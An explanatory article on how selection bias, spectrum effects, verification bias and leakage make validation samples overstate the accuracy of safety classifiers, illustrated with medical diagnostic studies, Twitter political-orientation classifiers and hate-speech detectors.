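# Selection bias in validation data and the accuracy of safety classifiers on deployed traffic

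## Why a validation sample can overstate accuracy

A safety classifier is a model that labels text, accounts or requests as harmful or acceptable. Social media companies use these classifiers to find hate speech and automated accounts. AI developers use them to screen what people type into a chatbot and what the chatbot writes back. The classifier is then often a guard model, which is a language model trained for this screening. A flag can lead to a refused request, a closed account or human review.

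Nobody can check every label by hand, so developers estimate a classifier's accuracy on a validation sample, a set of examples whose true labels they know or can establish. They run the classifier on the sample and count the errors. The resulting percentage depends on both the classifier and the sample, though readers tend to attribute it to the classifier alone. The same classifier can score far higher on one set of examples than on another.

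People who rely on a classifier want to know how well it works on deployed traffic, meaning everything it processes in actual use. Validation samples often come from elsewhere, because real traffic is private, harmful items in it are rare and expensive to find, and a new classifier has no traffic yet. Developers therefore write test prompts themselves, generate them with a language model, or pick out posts and accounts whose status is obvious. Prompts written, generated or selected for a test set are called curated prompts, while those that real users sent for their own purposes are organic prompts. Selection bias occurs when the way a sample is chosen makes it systematically different from the population of interest.

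### What a held-out split does

The held-out split is a standard safeguard against overfitting when validating a machine learning model. The developer shuffles the collection, trains the model on most of it, say 80%, and tests it on the rest. A model that has merely memorised its training examples will do badly on examples it has not seen.

Holding out a random fifth of a collection for validation does not correct selection bias, because that fifth has, apart from chance, the same make-up as the whole. If nine in ten of the harmful examples in the collection are blatant, about nine in ten of those in the held-out fifth will be too. The held-out score therefore estimates the classifier's performance on the population that the collection represents. Adding more data of the same kind makes this estimate more precise, but does not reduce the difference between performance on that population and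 performance on deployed traffic.

The split can also hide a flaw in how the data was collected. If a developer takes the harmful examples from prompts that security testers wrote and the harmless ones from a customer-service log, a model can separate the two by style and ignore the content. Style is then a dataset shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only because it reveals which dataset an example came from. The shortcut works as well on the held-out fifth as in training, but it may not work at all on deployed traffic, where harmful and harmless requests arrive through the same channel.

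### The measures

Most of the usual measures are calculated from four counts. True positives (TP) are harmful items that the classifier flags, and false negatives (FN) are harmful items that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless items that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items that it lets through. N is the total number of items.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
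| Prevalence | Share of harmful items in a population or sample | (TP + FN) / N |
| Recall, or sensitivity | Share of harmful items that the classifier flags | TP / (TP + FN) |
| False positive rate, or one minus specificity | Share of harmless items that the classifier flags | FP / (FP + TN) |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | Share of flagged items that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Accuracy | Share of all items that the classifier labels correctly | (TP + TN) / N |
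| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) |
| Macro F1 | F1 for each class in turn, averaged over the classes | (F1 of class 1 + … + F1 of class k) / k |
| AUC | Probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half | Area under the curve of recall against false positive rate |
| Average precision | Area under the precision-recall curve | Sum over thresholds of (rise in recall × precision at that threshold) |

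AUC and average precision require a classifier that scores each item. They summarise its performance across all possible flagging thresholds. The other measures in the table, except prevalence, describe performance at a single threshold.

Recall involves only harmful items and the false positive rate only harmless ones. Neither moves if the share of harmful items changes and everything else stays the same. Precision and accuracy do move. With π for prevalence, R for recall and F for the false positive rate:

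precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

accuracy = πR + (1 − π)(1 − F)

F1 also changes with prevalence because it includes precision. AUC does not directly depend on prevalence, but average precision does, because a random ranking has an average precision equal to the prevalence. An average precision of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance on a set that is half harmful, but would be excellent on one where one item in a thousand is harmful.

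Accuracy is especially misleading when harm is rare. If one item in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) lists 20 papers that document errors in applied machine learning. Four of them found badly chosen metrics in the work they reviewed, and the standard example of that error is using accuracy on heavily imbalanced data.

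### Prevalence

A classifier's accuracy on validation data can differ from its accuracy on traffic because the two have a different prevalence or a different mix of easy and hard cases, because only some items are labeled, or because training data has leaked into the test data.

The simplest reason is prevalence. Curated sets are often about half harmful, because a balanced set lets the developer measure both kinds of error without labelling an enormous number of examples. Precision on such a set then depends on the developer's chosen ratio as much as on the quality of the classifier. Medical researchers face the same limit. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, warns that a study that samples sick and healthy people separately cannot be used to estimate the probability of disease before or after the test.

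An artificial ratio of ill to healthy cases can be corrected for, though. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, started with 1,295 consecutive patients suspected of having deep vein thrombosis. They drew smaller samples with one, two, three or four healthy patients for each ill one, a hundred samples at each ratio. The precision of a common blood test, the D-dimer, was 0.30 in the full group, and the median over the samples was 0.30 at every ratio. A raw count in a half-and-half sample could not give that result for any useful test, so the healthy patients have to be weighted back up to their real share, which removes the effect of the artificial ratio. The correction worked because the ill and healthy patients came from the same stream. A developer who knows the prevalence on traffic can make the same correction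 with the formula above, provided that R and F are the same on traffic as in the sample, which very often they are not.

### Easy and hard cases

Medical researchers met this problem first, and its vocabulary comes from medicine. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why many diagnostic tests had proved valueless after an optimistic start. One of the two main faults they found was in the choice of patients. If either the ill or the healthy people in a study cover too narrow a range, the test can seem better than it is at confirming disease and at ruling it out. Later writers called this spectrum bias, meaning a change in recall or false positive rate caused by a different mix of easy and hard cases.

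*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains how a validation sample can overstate a test's accuracy. Doctors diagnose many diseases by setting a threshold on a continuous quantity, such as a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L for diabetes. The test measures this quantity with some error, which often matters for people near the threshold but rarely for people far from it. The test's error rates therefore depend on how many people in the sample are near the threshold. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations, each with 20% of people ill. In the first, the quantity clustered around a single mean, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the second, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99% because people fell into two well-separated groups, as can happen when researchers recruit ill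 people from a hospital and well people from the community. The paper also gives the example of a pregnancy test tried out at an antenatal clinic, where almost every woman is either obviously pregnant or accompanying a friend.

Harmfulness is a matter of degree too, and requests differ in how openly they show it. For a sample that contains several kinds of harmful item, recall is a weighted average:

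R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

Here w₁ is the share of harmful items that are of the first kind, and R₁ is the classifier's recall on that kind. The false positive rate is likewise a weighted average over the kinds of harmless item. If the weights change, both rates change, even though the classifier performs the same on each kind.

A dipstick test for urinary tract infection shows how much the weights can matter. Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues (1992), in *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests*, split their patients by how probable an infection had seemed before the test. The dipstick's sensitivity was 92% among the 107 patients with a high prior probability, who had many of the typical symptoms. It was 56% among the 259 with a low prior probability, though the confidence interval for that figure was very wide. Machine-learning studies can produce the same effect by leaving out difficult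 cases. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study on predicting autism that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so the reported performance was probably too high for the population the study made claims about. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that local referral practices can also remove cases before anyone draws a sample. Keyword filters and user reports can similarly narrow the range of posts that reach a labelling team.

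In 1999, epidemiologists examined how much study design can inflate published accuracy figures by comparing 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests from 184 studies. Evaluations that compared patients who had the disease with a separate control group reported diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as evaluations in an ordinary clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of a positive result among the ill divided by the odds of one among the well, or [R/(1 − R)] / [F/(1 − F)]. Tripling it is a smaller change in accuracy than it sounds. A test with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate has an odds ratio of 16. Tripling that to 48 corresponds to about 87% recall and a 13% false positive rate, if the errors stay symmetrical.

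A later analysis of 487 studies estimated an inflation factor of 4.9 for the extreme design, which compares severe cases with healthy controls. But only five studies had used that design, and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so these data alone do not rule out no inflation. The effect was severe for a laboratory test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size evidently depends on the test, so it would be unwise to apply either factor to safety classifiers.

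Correcting for prevalence closes only part of such a gap. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical doctor who reads two reports on the same test for bacterial infection, in a practice where 10% of the relevant patients have one. The first report compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from its orthopaedic clinic, and puts sensitivity and specificity at 97% each. At 10% prevalence, these rates imply that 78% of positive results are true. In the second report, which tested a general population, sensitivity was 72% and specificity 92%, which imply that only 50% are true. Both calculations use the correct prevalence, but a doctor who trusts the first report would be misled because its error rates came from patients unlike those in the practice.

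### Items without labels

A developer with live traffic could in principle avoid these problems by sampling from that traffic, but someone has to supply the true label for each item, usually after reading it. On many platforms, reviewers read mainly the items the classifier flagged, so the classifier's output largely determines which items get a true label. The resulting error is called verification bias.

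Cronin and Vickers (2008) work through a hypothetical screening programme in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Doctors scan 500 people for cancer, and 100 scans look abnormal. They biopsy 75 of the people with abnormal scans and find cancer in 50. They biopsy only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans and find cancer in five. Among the biopsied people alone, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers (91% sensitivity) and cleared 35 of 60 people without cancer (58% specificity).

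But each biopsied person with a normal scan represents ten people. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans (100 × 50/75) and 50 among the normal ones (400 × 5/40). Corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%, and corrected specificity is 91%. The naive figures showed the reverse, high sensitivity and low specificity. In the terms used for safety classifiers, they greatly overstated both recall and the false positive rate. Precision, at 50 out of 75, needs no correction as long as the 75 biopsied people with abnormal scans are typical of all 100. This is why a platform can often report its precision with some confidence and its recall with hardly any. If reviewers read only flagged items, they can't record a miss, so recall on the reviewed items is 100% by construction.

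The correction also depends on very few cases. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers then simulated a screening study with 5,000 people, 10% of them ill, and a true AUC of 0.750. When only about 10% of the people had a verified diagnosis, five repetitions gave corrected AUCs from 0.550 to 0.852. They estimate that such a study is about as statistically precise as a fully verified study of 100 people. Harmful items are even rarer in most traffic, so a few labelled misses can change the estimate substantially, and reviewers need to deliberately sample unflagged items to find even those few.

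The simple correction also assumes that only the test result influenced who got a biopsy. User reports violate that assumption if people mostly report blatant cases.

Labels can also mislead when they come from different sources for different items. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, sort the biases of such studies into five kinds, four of which concern how researchers establish the truth. One of these is differential verification, where people with positive and negative results get different reference tests. A platform does this if human reviewers judge the flagged items and a cheaper model judges the rest. According to the methods review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, the resulting bias can go in either direction. The other fault that Ransohoff and Feinstein identified in 1978 is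 a related one, in which the diagnosis is not independent of the test. This happens when a reviewer can see the classifier's flag while deciding on the label.

### Leakage

Leakage is a separate error that can occur even in a representative sample. It happens when information from the test data reaches the model during training, so that the test partly measures how well the model remembers. Causes include having duplicates in both the training and test data, choosing features using the whole dataset, and using a feature that gives the answer away. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. Their survey found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers.

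Their taxonomy uses "leakage" more broadly, for any test set that does not come from the population of interest. That includes sampling bias, and the autism study appears under that heading. Their usage is defensible, since duplicates and selection bias inflate a claim in the same way. But the two faults behave differently if the developer collects a fresh batch from the same source, with no overlap with the old one, and runs the test again. A score inflated by duplicates will fall, while one inflated by selection bias will stay the same because the fresh batch has the same bias.

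Unrepresentative samples often also have overlap between the training and test sets. When one patient contributes tissue samples to both sets, the model can recognise the patient, and Kapoor and Narayanan report such a case from histopathology. A narrow source makes overlap more likely. If a few prolific authors wrote most of the hateful posts in a collection, as in some published hate-speech work, the sample is unrepresentative and a random split also puts the same authors in both sets.

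### A worked example

The following invented example combines the effects of prevalence and spectrum and leaves out missing labels and leakage. A classifier screens requests to an AI system. It flags 98% of explicit harmful requests and 60% of veiled ones, which are disguised by a story or a professional pretext. It also flags 0.2% of ordinary harmless requests and 10% of look-alikes, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses. These four rates stay fixed throughout the example.

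The developer builds a curated set of 2,000 requests, half of them harmful. Of the 1,000 harmful requests, 900 are explicit and 100 are veiled. The classifier flags 882 of the explicit requests and 60 of the veiled ones, for a recall of 94.2%. Of the 1,000 harmless requests, 500 are ordinary and 500 are look-alikes. The classifier flags 1 ordinary request and 50 look-alikes, for a false positive rate of 5.1%. Of the 993 requests it flags, 942 are harmful, for a precision of 94.9%. It classifies 1,891 of the 2,000 requests correctly, for an accuracy of 94.6%.

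The classifier then goes live. Out of a million requests, 1,000 are harmful, a prevalence of 0.1%. People who want something harmful have learned to be discreet, so 400 of these requests are explicit and 600 are veiled. The classifier flags 392 of the explicit requests and 360 of the veiled ones, so recall is 752 out of 1,000, or 75.2%. Of the 999,000 harmless requests, 99% are ordinary and the rest look like harmful ones. The classifier flags about 1,978 of the ordinary requests and 999 of the look-alikes, for a total of 2,977 false alarms. Accuracy is 99.7%, but precision is 752 out of 3,729, or 20.2%, which means about four false alarms for each correct flag.

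Two further columns in the table below change one thing at a time.

| | Curated set | Curated mix, 0.1% prevalence | Traffic mix, 50% prevalence | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 94.2% | 94.2% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| False positive rate | 5.1% | 5.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Precision | 94.9% | 1.8% | 99.6% | 20.2% |
| F1 | 94.5% | 3.6% | 85.7% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 94.6% | 94.9% | 87.5% | 99.7% |

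Between the curated set and traffic, accuracy rises by five points, while recall falls by 19 points and precision by 75. The classifier does worse on traffic as measured by recall, precision and F1, but better as measured by accuracy and the false positive rate, so "worse on traffic" has no definite meaning without a named metric. Accuracy is the poorest choice here because a classifier that flagged nothing would reach 99.9% on this traffic and beat the real one.

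The middle columns show that the causes can move precision in opposite directions. Low prevalence alone would lower precision to 1.8%. The traffic mix raises it back to 20.2%, because look-alikes make up half of the harmless requests in the curated set but only 1% of those in traffic. A developer who took recall and false positive rate from the curated set and corrected only for prevalence would have forecast a precision eleven times too low.

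A curated set can therefore also understate performance, and a set of deliberately hard cases usually will on some measures. The analysis of 487 medical studies may offer a parallel. Diagnostic odds ratios were about half as high when researchers chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test as when they chose patients by their symptoms. The analysts guessed that patients who obviously had or obviously lacked the disease had skipped the test.

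Suppose testers assemble a validation set for the invented classifier that contains only veiled requests and harmless look-alikes, in equal numbers. Recall on that set is 60%, against 75.2% on traffic, and the false positive rate is 10%, more than thirty times the rate on traffic. Accuracy is 75%. Precision is nevertheless 85.7%, four times the traffic figure, only because half the set is harmful.

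## Political orientation on Twitter: politicians against ordinary users

Research outside safety produced an early measurement of how misleading a validation sample can be. Around 2010, researchers began training models to infer whether a Twitter account's owner was a Republican or a Democrat. Several papers reported accuracies above 90%, and one reported 95%. In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, Cohen and Ruths (2013) argued that these accuracies came from testing on an unusual group of people. Ruths had co-written one of the earlier papers, which reported 93%.

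To test such a model, researchers need users whose politics they know, but most people on Twitter never state theirs. The earlier studies therefore used politicians, people listed in online directories of party supporters, and people who named a side in their profile. Choosing users who have declared a side is popular because the labels take almost no effort to collect. But these users also tend to tweet about their side, and the classifier uses those tweets, so they are easier to classify as well as easier to label. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias, because the sample consists of the clearest cases.

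### Three samples

Cohen and Ruths built three samples of users in May 2012 and downloaded each user's latest 1,000 tweets. The political figures were 397 governors, senators and representatives, whose party is public knowledge. The 1,837 politically active users had written "Republican", "Democrat", "conservative" or "liberal" in their profiles, and the researchers read each profile to remove people who had named a side only to attack it. For the politically modest users, they started with 10,000 ordinary US accounts whose profiles mentioned no party or partisan hashtag.

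The modest users were hard to label because reading 1,000 tweets per person was impractical. Cohen and Ruths instead selected at most ten political tweets from each user and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site, to judge them. Five workers labeled each of 1,500 users as Republican, Democrat or unknown. A user entered the sample if at least three of the five chose the same party.

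To find the ten tweets, Cohen and Ruths searched for hashtags that were common among the politicians but that neither party used much more than the other. Partisan hashtags would have biased the test, because a search for a tag popular with Republican politicians would have picked out people who tweet like Republican politicians. The workers would probably have labelled them Republican because of the tag, and the classifier could then have used the same tag to predict that label.

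Some of the neutral tags may have been partisan. A hashtag counted as common if the politicians had used it more than 50 times, and as partisan only if one party had used it at least 75 more times than the other. A tag with 60 uses, all by Republicans, would have counted as neutral. If there were many such tags, the modest users were somewhat more partisan than Cohen and Ruths intended.

### Accuracy on each sample

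The main classifier was a support vector machine, a standard method at the time. It used the words, hashtags and mentions most typical of each party, along with statistics such as how often a user tweeted. Cohen and Ruths measured accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation, in which the classifier trains on nine tenths of a sample and labels the remaining tenth, repeating the process until every tenth has been labeled. The guessing column below, calculated from their party counts, shows the accuracy of always naming the larger party.

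| Sample | Users | Accuracy | Always guessing the larger party | Topic overlap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political figures | 397 | 91% | 51% | 37% |
| Politically active | 1,837 | 84% | 53% | 48% |
| Politically modest | 262 | 68% | 60% | 61% |

The classifier's accuracy is 23 points lower for modest users than for political figures. This difference understates the loss, because the classifier's margin over guessing falls further, from 40 points among the political figures to eight among the modest users (157 Democrats and 105 Republicans).

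Cohen and Ruths attributed the fall to differences in vocabulary. They used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, to find the topics typical of each party's users. The last column shows how far the two parties' topics overlapped. Among modest users, Republicans and Democrats mostly talked about the same things. The most partisan quarter of hashtags accounted for 44% of the politicians' hashtag use but 24% of the modest users', which is about what one would expect if people used all hashtags equally. The hashtag #obamacare ranked fifth among politicians and 4,113th among modest users.

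Cohen and Ruths then trained a classifier on each sample and tested it on the other two. Their table below shows the results, with the cross-validated figures on the diagonal.

| | Figures | Active | Modest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 91% | 72% | 66% |
| Active | 62% | 84% | 69% |
| Modest | 54% | 57% | 68% |

Cohen and Ruths did not label whether the rows or the columns of the table are the training samples. If the rows are, a classifier trained on politicians scored 66% on modest users and one trained on active users scored 69%, a point better than one trained on modest users. Modest users would then be hard to classify whatever the training sample. If the columns are, those two scores are 54% and 57%, both worse than always guessing Democrat. They concluded that classifiers do not transfer from one type of user to another. Both readings show large losses in accuracy between political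 figures and active users, but only the column reading shows any real loss on modest users.

### Errors in the published figures

Several numbers elsewhere in the paper contradict these tables. In the introduction, Cohen and Ruths write that a classifier trained on politicians was right about only 11% of modest users, but no cell in the table is near that. The figure is also implausible, because with two parties, swapping the classifier's answers would make it right 89% of the time. They describe transfer as worse than a random guess, which would be right about half the time, yet every cell is above 50%. Accuracy on ordinary users is 65% in the abstract but 68% in the tables, and the number of modest users is 327 in the text but 262 in the tables.

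The publisher's page for Cohen and Ruths still had the 65% in June 2026, with no correction notice. The results don't support the 11%, so quoting it would be a mistake. The difference between 65% and 68% matters less because it is smaller than the sampling error. With 262 users, a rough 95% interval around 68% runs from 62% to 74%, still well below the 84% for active users.

### Other explanations for the drop

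The crowd workers may simply have got many labels wrong. Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, raise this objection. It is possible to work out how bad the labels would have to be. If a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, a classifier with true accuracy a will appear to have an accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

About 24% of the labels would have to be wrong for a true accuracy of 84% to be measured as 68%, and 28% for a true accuracy of 91%.

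Labels that bad are possible. The workers saw at most ten tweets per person and earned ten cents for every 25 people, and Cohen and Ruths don't report checking the labels against what the users would have said. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough comparison. Five annotators judged Reddit users from a sample of their comments, and their majority vote matched the reference label 92% of the time. Correcting for an 8% error rate would raise the 68% only to about 71%. But the Reddit users were regulars in partisan forums, so the Twitter workers probably made more mistakes. Wrong labels also harm training, which the formula ignores. Label noise probably explains part of the drop, but it would have to be severe to explain all of it.

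A small training set is a weaker explanation for the low accuracy on modest users. The political figures sample is not much larger than the modest one, yet the classifier reached 91% on it. Cohen and Ruths also had a sample of 196 users from one of the earlier studies, which lacked some of the usual features, and accuracy on it was 87%. A diffuse vocabulary takes more examples to learn than a uniform one, so a larger sample of modest users might have helped. But the classifier trained on 1,837 active users scored at most 69% on modest users, whichever way one reads the table.

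The 68% figure may overstate the method's accuracy. The modest users were about 3% of the 10,000 accounts that Cohen and Ruths began with. All of them had tweeted about politics, and at least three out of five workers had named the same party for each user after reading those tweets. This excluded people who never mention politics and people whose tweets left the workers undecided. A two-party classifier applied to all of Twitter would assign a party to each of them too.

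### Labels from a survey

Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues avoided crowd labels by having 3,938 US Twitter users, recruited through a survey company, place themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. The analysis excluded the 399 people who chose "apathetic" or "other", leaving 3,539. For comparison, the researchers used the older method to collect 13,651 users who each followed four prominent politicians from one side and none of four from the other.

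The followers of politicians used political words much more often than the survey sample did. Political words made up 2.6% of what conservative followers wrote and 3.0% of what liberal followers wrote. In the survey sample, the share was about 0.8% at either end of the political scale and 0.4% in the middle.

The next table gives AUCs (0.5 is chance) for classifiers that used only political terms. The rows are the training groups. The paper's caption swaps the rows and columns, but only this reading fits the text and the pattern of results.

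| Trained on | Very conservative or very liberal | Conservative or liberal | Moderately conservative or moderately liberal | Followers of politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group it was tested on | 0.785 | 0.679 | 0.590 | 0.972 |
| Followers of politicians | 0.766 | 0.677 | 0.625 | 0.972 |
| Moderately conservative or moderately liberal | 0.727 | 0.636 | 0.590 | 0.891 |

The bottom row is better evidence than anything in Cohen and Ruths that measured accuracy depends on which users are tested. A classifier trained on people with mild political views had an AUC of 0.59 on other people like them and 0.89 on followers of politicians. Its training data and features were the same in both tests, so a small or noisy training set cannot explain the difference.

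The results are also evidence against the claim that classifiers do not transfer. A classifier trained on followers of politicians did about as well on each survey group as one trained on that group, and slightly better on the group with the mildest views. When it used general word clusters instead of political terms, its score fell by up to 0.08. Training on vocal partisans therefore seems to have done limited harm, although testing on them gave badly misleading results.

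These tests are also easier than real use, because each one leaves out everyone who isn't on one of the two sides. When Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues used a model to place people on all seven points of the scale, its best accuracy was 27.6%, compared with 19.6% for always choosing the most common answer. A paid survey panel is also not a random sample of Twitter users, and about two thirds of this one were women.

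### Later tests on declared partisans

Selection by self-declaration remained common after these papers. *Party Prediction for Twitter* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) surveyed published methods with reported accuracies from 66% to 97%. The 97% is an AUC rather than an accuracy. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues obtained it (0.972) on the followers of politicians and presented it as an artefact of how researchers choose users. Pelrine and colleagues explain in their text that the result depends heavily on the users, but anyone who took the number from their table would miss this.

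Their own experiments, on about 14,000 members of the public who had tweeted about the 2020 US election, gave much better results than those of 2013, with the best methods reaching nearly 98% accuracy. They also trained on politicians and tested on the public, mainly using label propagation, which gives a user the party of the accounts they are connected to. Accuracy was 97% when the connections were followers and 96% when they were retweets, close to the figures for training on the public itself. It fell to 82% with hashtags. With mentions it was only 58%, perhaps because politicians often mention their opponents.

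But the researchers found these members of the public by looking for words such as "conservative", "progressive" or "Trump" in their profiles. They are comparable to the active users of 2013, so the near-98% should be compared with the 84%, not the 68%. Newer methods probably explain much of that improvement. The three most accurate were language models that read only a user's tweets, and label propagation on retweets was less than a percentage point behind. It is still unclear how well these methods work on people who don't share their political views, and Pelrine and colleagues leave independent and apolitical users to future work.

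One widely used method infers a person's party from the accounts they follow. It scored 78% in its original test, on some 42,000 users whose party came from voter registration records, and 96% on users who had declared their party on Twitter. The kind of user may explain part of the difference, though the two tests were also years apart. The registered voters were a less selected group, and their party labels did not depend on anything they had written on Twitter.

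Declared partisans are not a uniform group either. Alkiek, Zhang and Jurgens (2022), in *Classification without (Proper) Representation*, labelled about 574,000 Reddit users by a political tag beside their username, a comment stating their politics or, for most, activity in a partisan forum. A text classifier trained on tagged users had an AUC of 0.71 on other tagged users, 0.61 on those who had stated their politics and 0.55 on the forum users. The best model scored 0.60 across all users. It read at most 20 comments per person, and the researchers had removed any in which people named their side, so the low scores partly reflect how little information it had.

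### Language models

Large language models can infer political orientation without training on labelled users, which removes one source of bias, but the choice of test users matters as much as before. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 3,511 members of a debating site who had listed their party and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were well received in one of two partisan forums. The model's macro F1 on political text was 0.75 for the debaters and 0.83 for the Reddit users, compared with 0.69 and 0.80 on text about other subjects. They caution that their sample favours people more willing than average to signal their politics, and that the results may not apply to the wider population.

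Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, used a sample closer to ordinary users, 1,384 accounts whose owners had answered a survey in 2018. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, only the account name and let them look the person up. The models had to guess age, gender, social class and politics, and were wrong most often about politics. That question had three possible answers, and GPT-4o was right more than half the time, while o3 was right half the time or less.

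Even that result may overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers had merged three of the survey's five answers into "moderate", and a model that always gave that answer might have scored well. But other features of the test could have made it harder than necessary. The labels were years old, and only 18% of the original survey participants lived in the United States, so "liberal" and "conservative" will not have meant the same thing to all of them. Both models are also now out of date, and a newer one might do better on the same accounts.

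## Hate speech detectors tested on a few prolific authors

Hate speech is rare even on social media. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive. Researchers who want thousands of hateful examples therefore search for slurs and heated topics, or download the posts of people who have been hateful before. A handful of people can end up having written most of the hateful posts in a collection made this way, a fault the political samples did not have.

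### The Waseem and Hovy tweets

*Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016) introduced what became one of the most widely used collections of hateful tweets. Waseem and Hovy gathered 136,052 tweets over two months and labelled 16,914 of them: 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither. Their search terms included slurs, phrases such as "islam terrorism", and the hashtag of an Australian cooking programme whose female contestants attracted sexist remarks. They also noted a small number of prolific users. They labelled the tweets themselves using eleven written criteria, and an outside annotator reviewed the labels. Their classifier, a logistic regression on short strings of letters, had an F1 of 73.9 out of 100.

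Later systems seemed to do far better on the same tweets. Badjatiya and colleagues reported an F1 of 93 in 2017, and Agrawal and Awekar reported 94 in 2018. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) wanted to test both systems on other tweets. They first repeated the published experiments with the original code, on the 14,949 tweets still online. They got almost the same scores, but they found from the code that both experiments had leakage.

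### Two kinds of leakage

Badjatiya and colleagues first trained a neural network to label tweets. During training, the network gave each word a list of numbers that reflected the kind of tweet it appeared in. They then averaged these lists over the words in each tweet and trained a set of decision trees to label the tweet from the averages. They tested the decision trees by ten-fold cross-validation, but they had trained the neural network on the whole collection, including the labels of the test tweets.

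Suppose a misspelt word occurs in only one tweet, which is racist. If the network trains on all the tweets, it will move the word's numbers towards those of other words in racist tweets. When the tweet is tested, its average will already be closer to those of other racist tweets, even though the decision trees were not trained on any tweet containing the word. If the network trains only on the other nine tenths of the tweets, it learns nothing about the word, and this advantage disappears.

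Agrawal and Awekar made a different mistake. Hateful tweets were in the minority, so they included each one three times to balance the classes, a technique known as oversampling. They did this before splitting the collection into training and test sets, so copies of the same tweet could land on both sides. Arango and colleagues calculate how often this happens when 15% of the data goes into the test set. The probability that a given hateful tweet has copies on both sides is

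3 × 0.15 × 0.85² + 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 ≈ 0.38

They conclude that a trivial rule, flagging only test tweets identical to one in the training set, would find 38% of the hateful tweets with no false alarms.

This understates the problem, because most of the other 62% of hateful tweets have all three copies in the training set and so are never tested. If a hateful copy is in the test set, the probability that at least one of the other two copies is in the training set is 1 − 0.15², or about 98%. The trivial rule would therefore have a recall of about 98% on the test set, or 99% with ten-fold cross-validation.

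Arango and colleagues corrected both errors. They learned the numbers representing each word from the training tweets alone, and they copied hateful tweets only after the split. The table shows F1 before and after these corrections.

| Class | Badjatiya and colleagues, with leakage | Corrected | Agrawal and Awekar, with leakage | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 96.1 | 88.1 | 93.4 | 88.3 |
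| Racist | 94.0 | 70.2 | 95.4 | 75.0 |
| Sexist | 89.3 | 60.9 | 94.6 | 75.5 |
| Macro F1 | 93.1 | 73.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 |

Scores fell most on the hateful classes. After correction, the system by Badjatiya and colleagues scores about the same as the 2016 logistic regression, and the one by Agrawal and Awekar scores about six points higher. The comparison is rough because some tweets had since disappeared, but most of the apparent progress over the 2016 result seems to have come from leakage.

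### Two prolific authors

The corrected scores still come from random splits of an unusual collection. Waseem and Hovy reported that nine users wrote all of the racist tweets, but not how unequal the contributions were. Arango and colleagues found that one user wrote 96% of the racist tweets and another wrote 44% of the sexist ones. A random split puts tweets by both users in the training and test sets, so a classifier can score well by learning how these two people write.

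A simple rule could label everything by one user racist, everything by the other sexist, and everything else harmless. About 12% of the tweets are racist and 20% sexist. This rule finds 96% of the racist tweets and 44% of the sexist ones, with no false alarms. Arango and colleagues put its F1 at 87. Averaging the F1 of the three classes, as they do in their tables, gives about 84. Either figure is higher than both systems' corrected scores, even though the rule ignores what the tweets say.

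Arango and colleagues then tested the systems on author-disjoint splits, which put all of a user's tweets in either the training set or the test set, so recognising an author does not help. They made three splits and merged the racist and sexist tweets into one hateful class. Macro F1 was 43.9 for the system by Badjatiya and colleagues and 34.9 for the one by Agrawal and Awekar. A classifier that never flagged anything would have averaged about 32.

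Recall gives a fairer comparison than macro F1, because a macro F1 over two classes is not strictly comparable with one over three. Judging by their recall on each kind of hateful tweet, the two systems found at least 54% and 79% of the hateful tweets on random splits with the leakage removed. They found 15% and 3.5% when tested on authors who were not in their training data.

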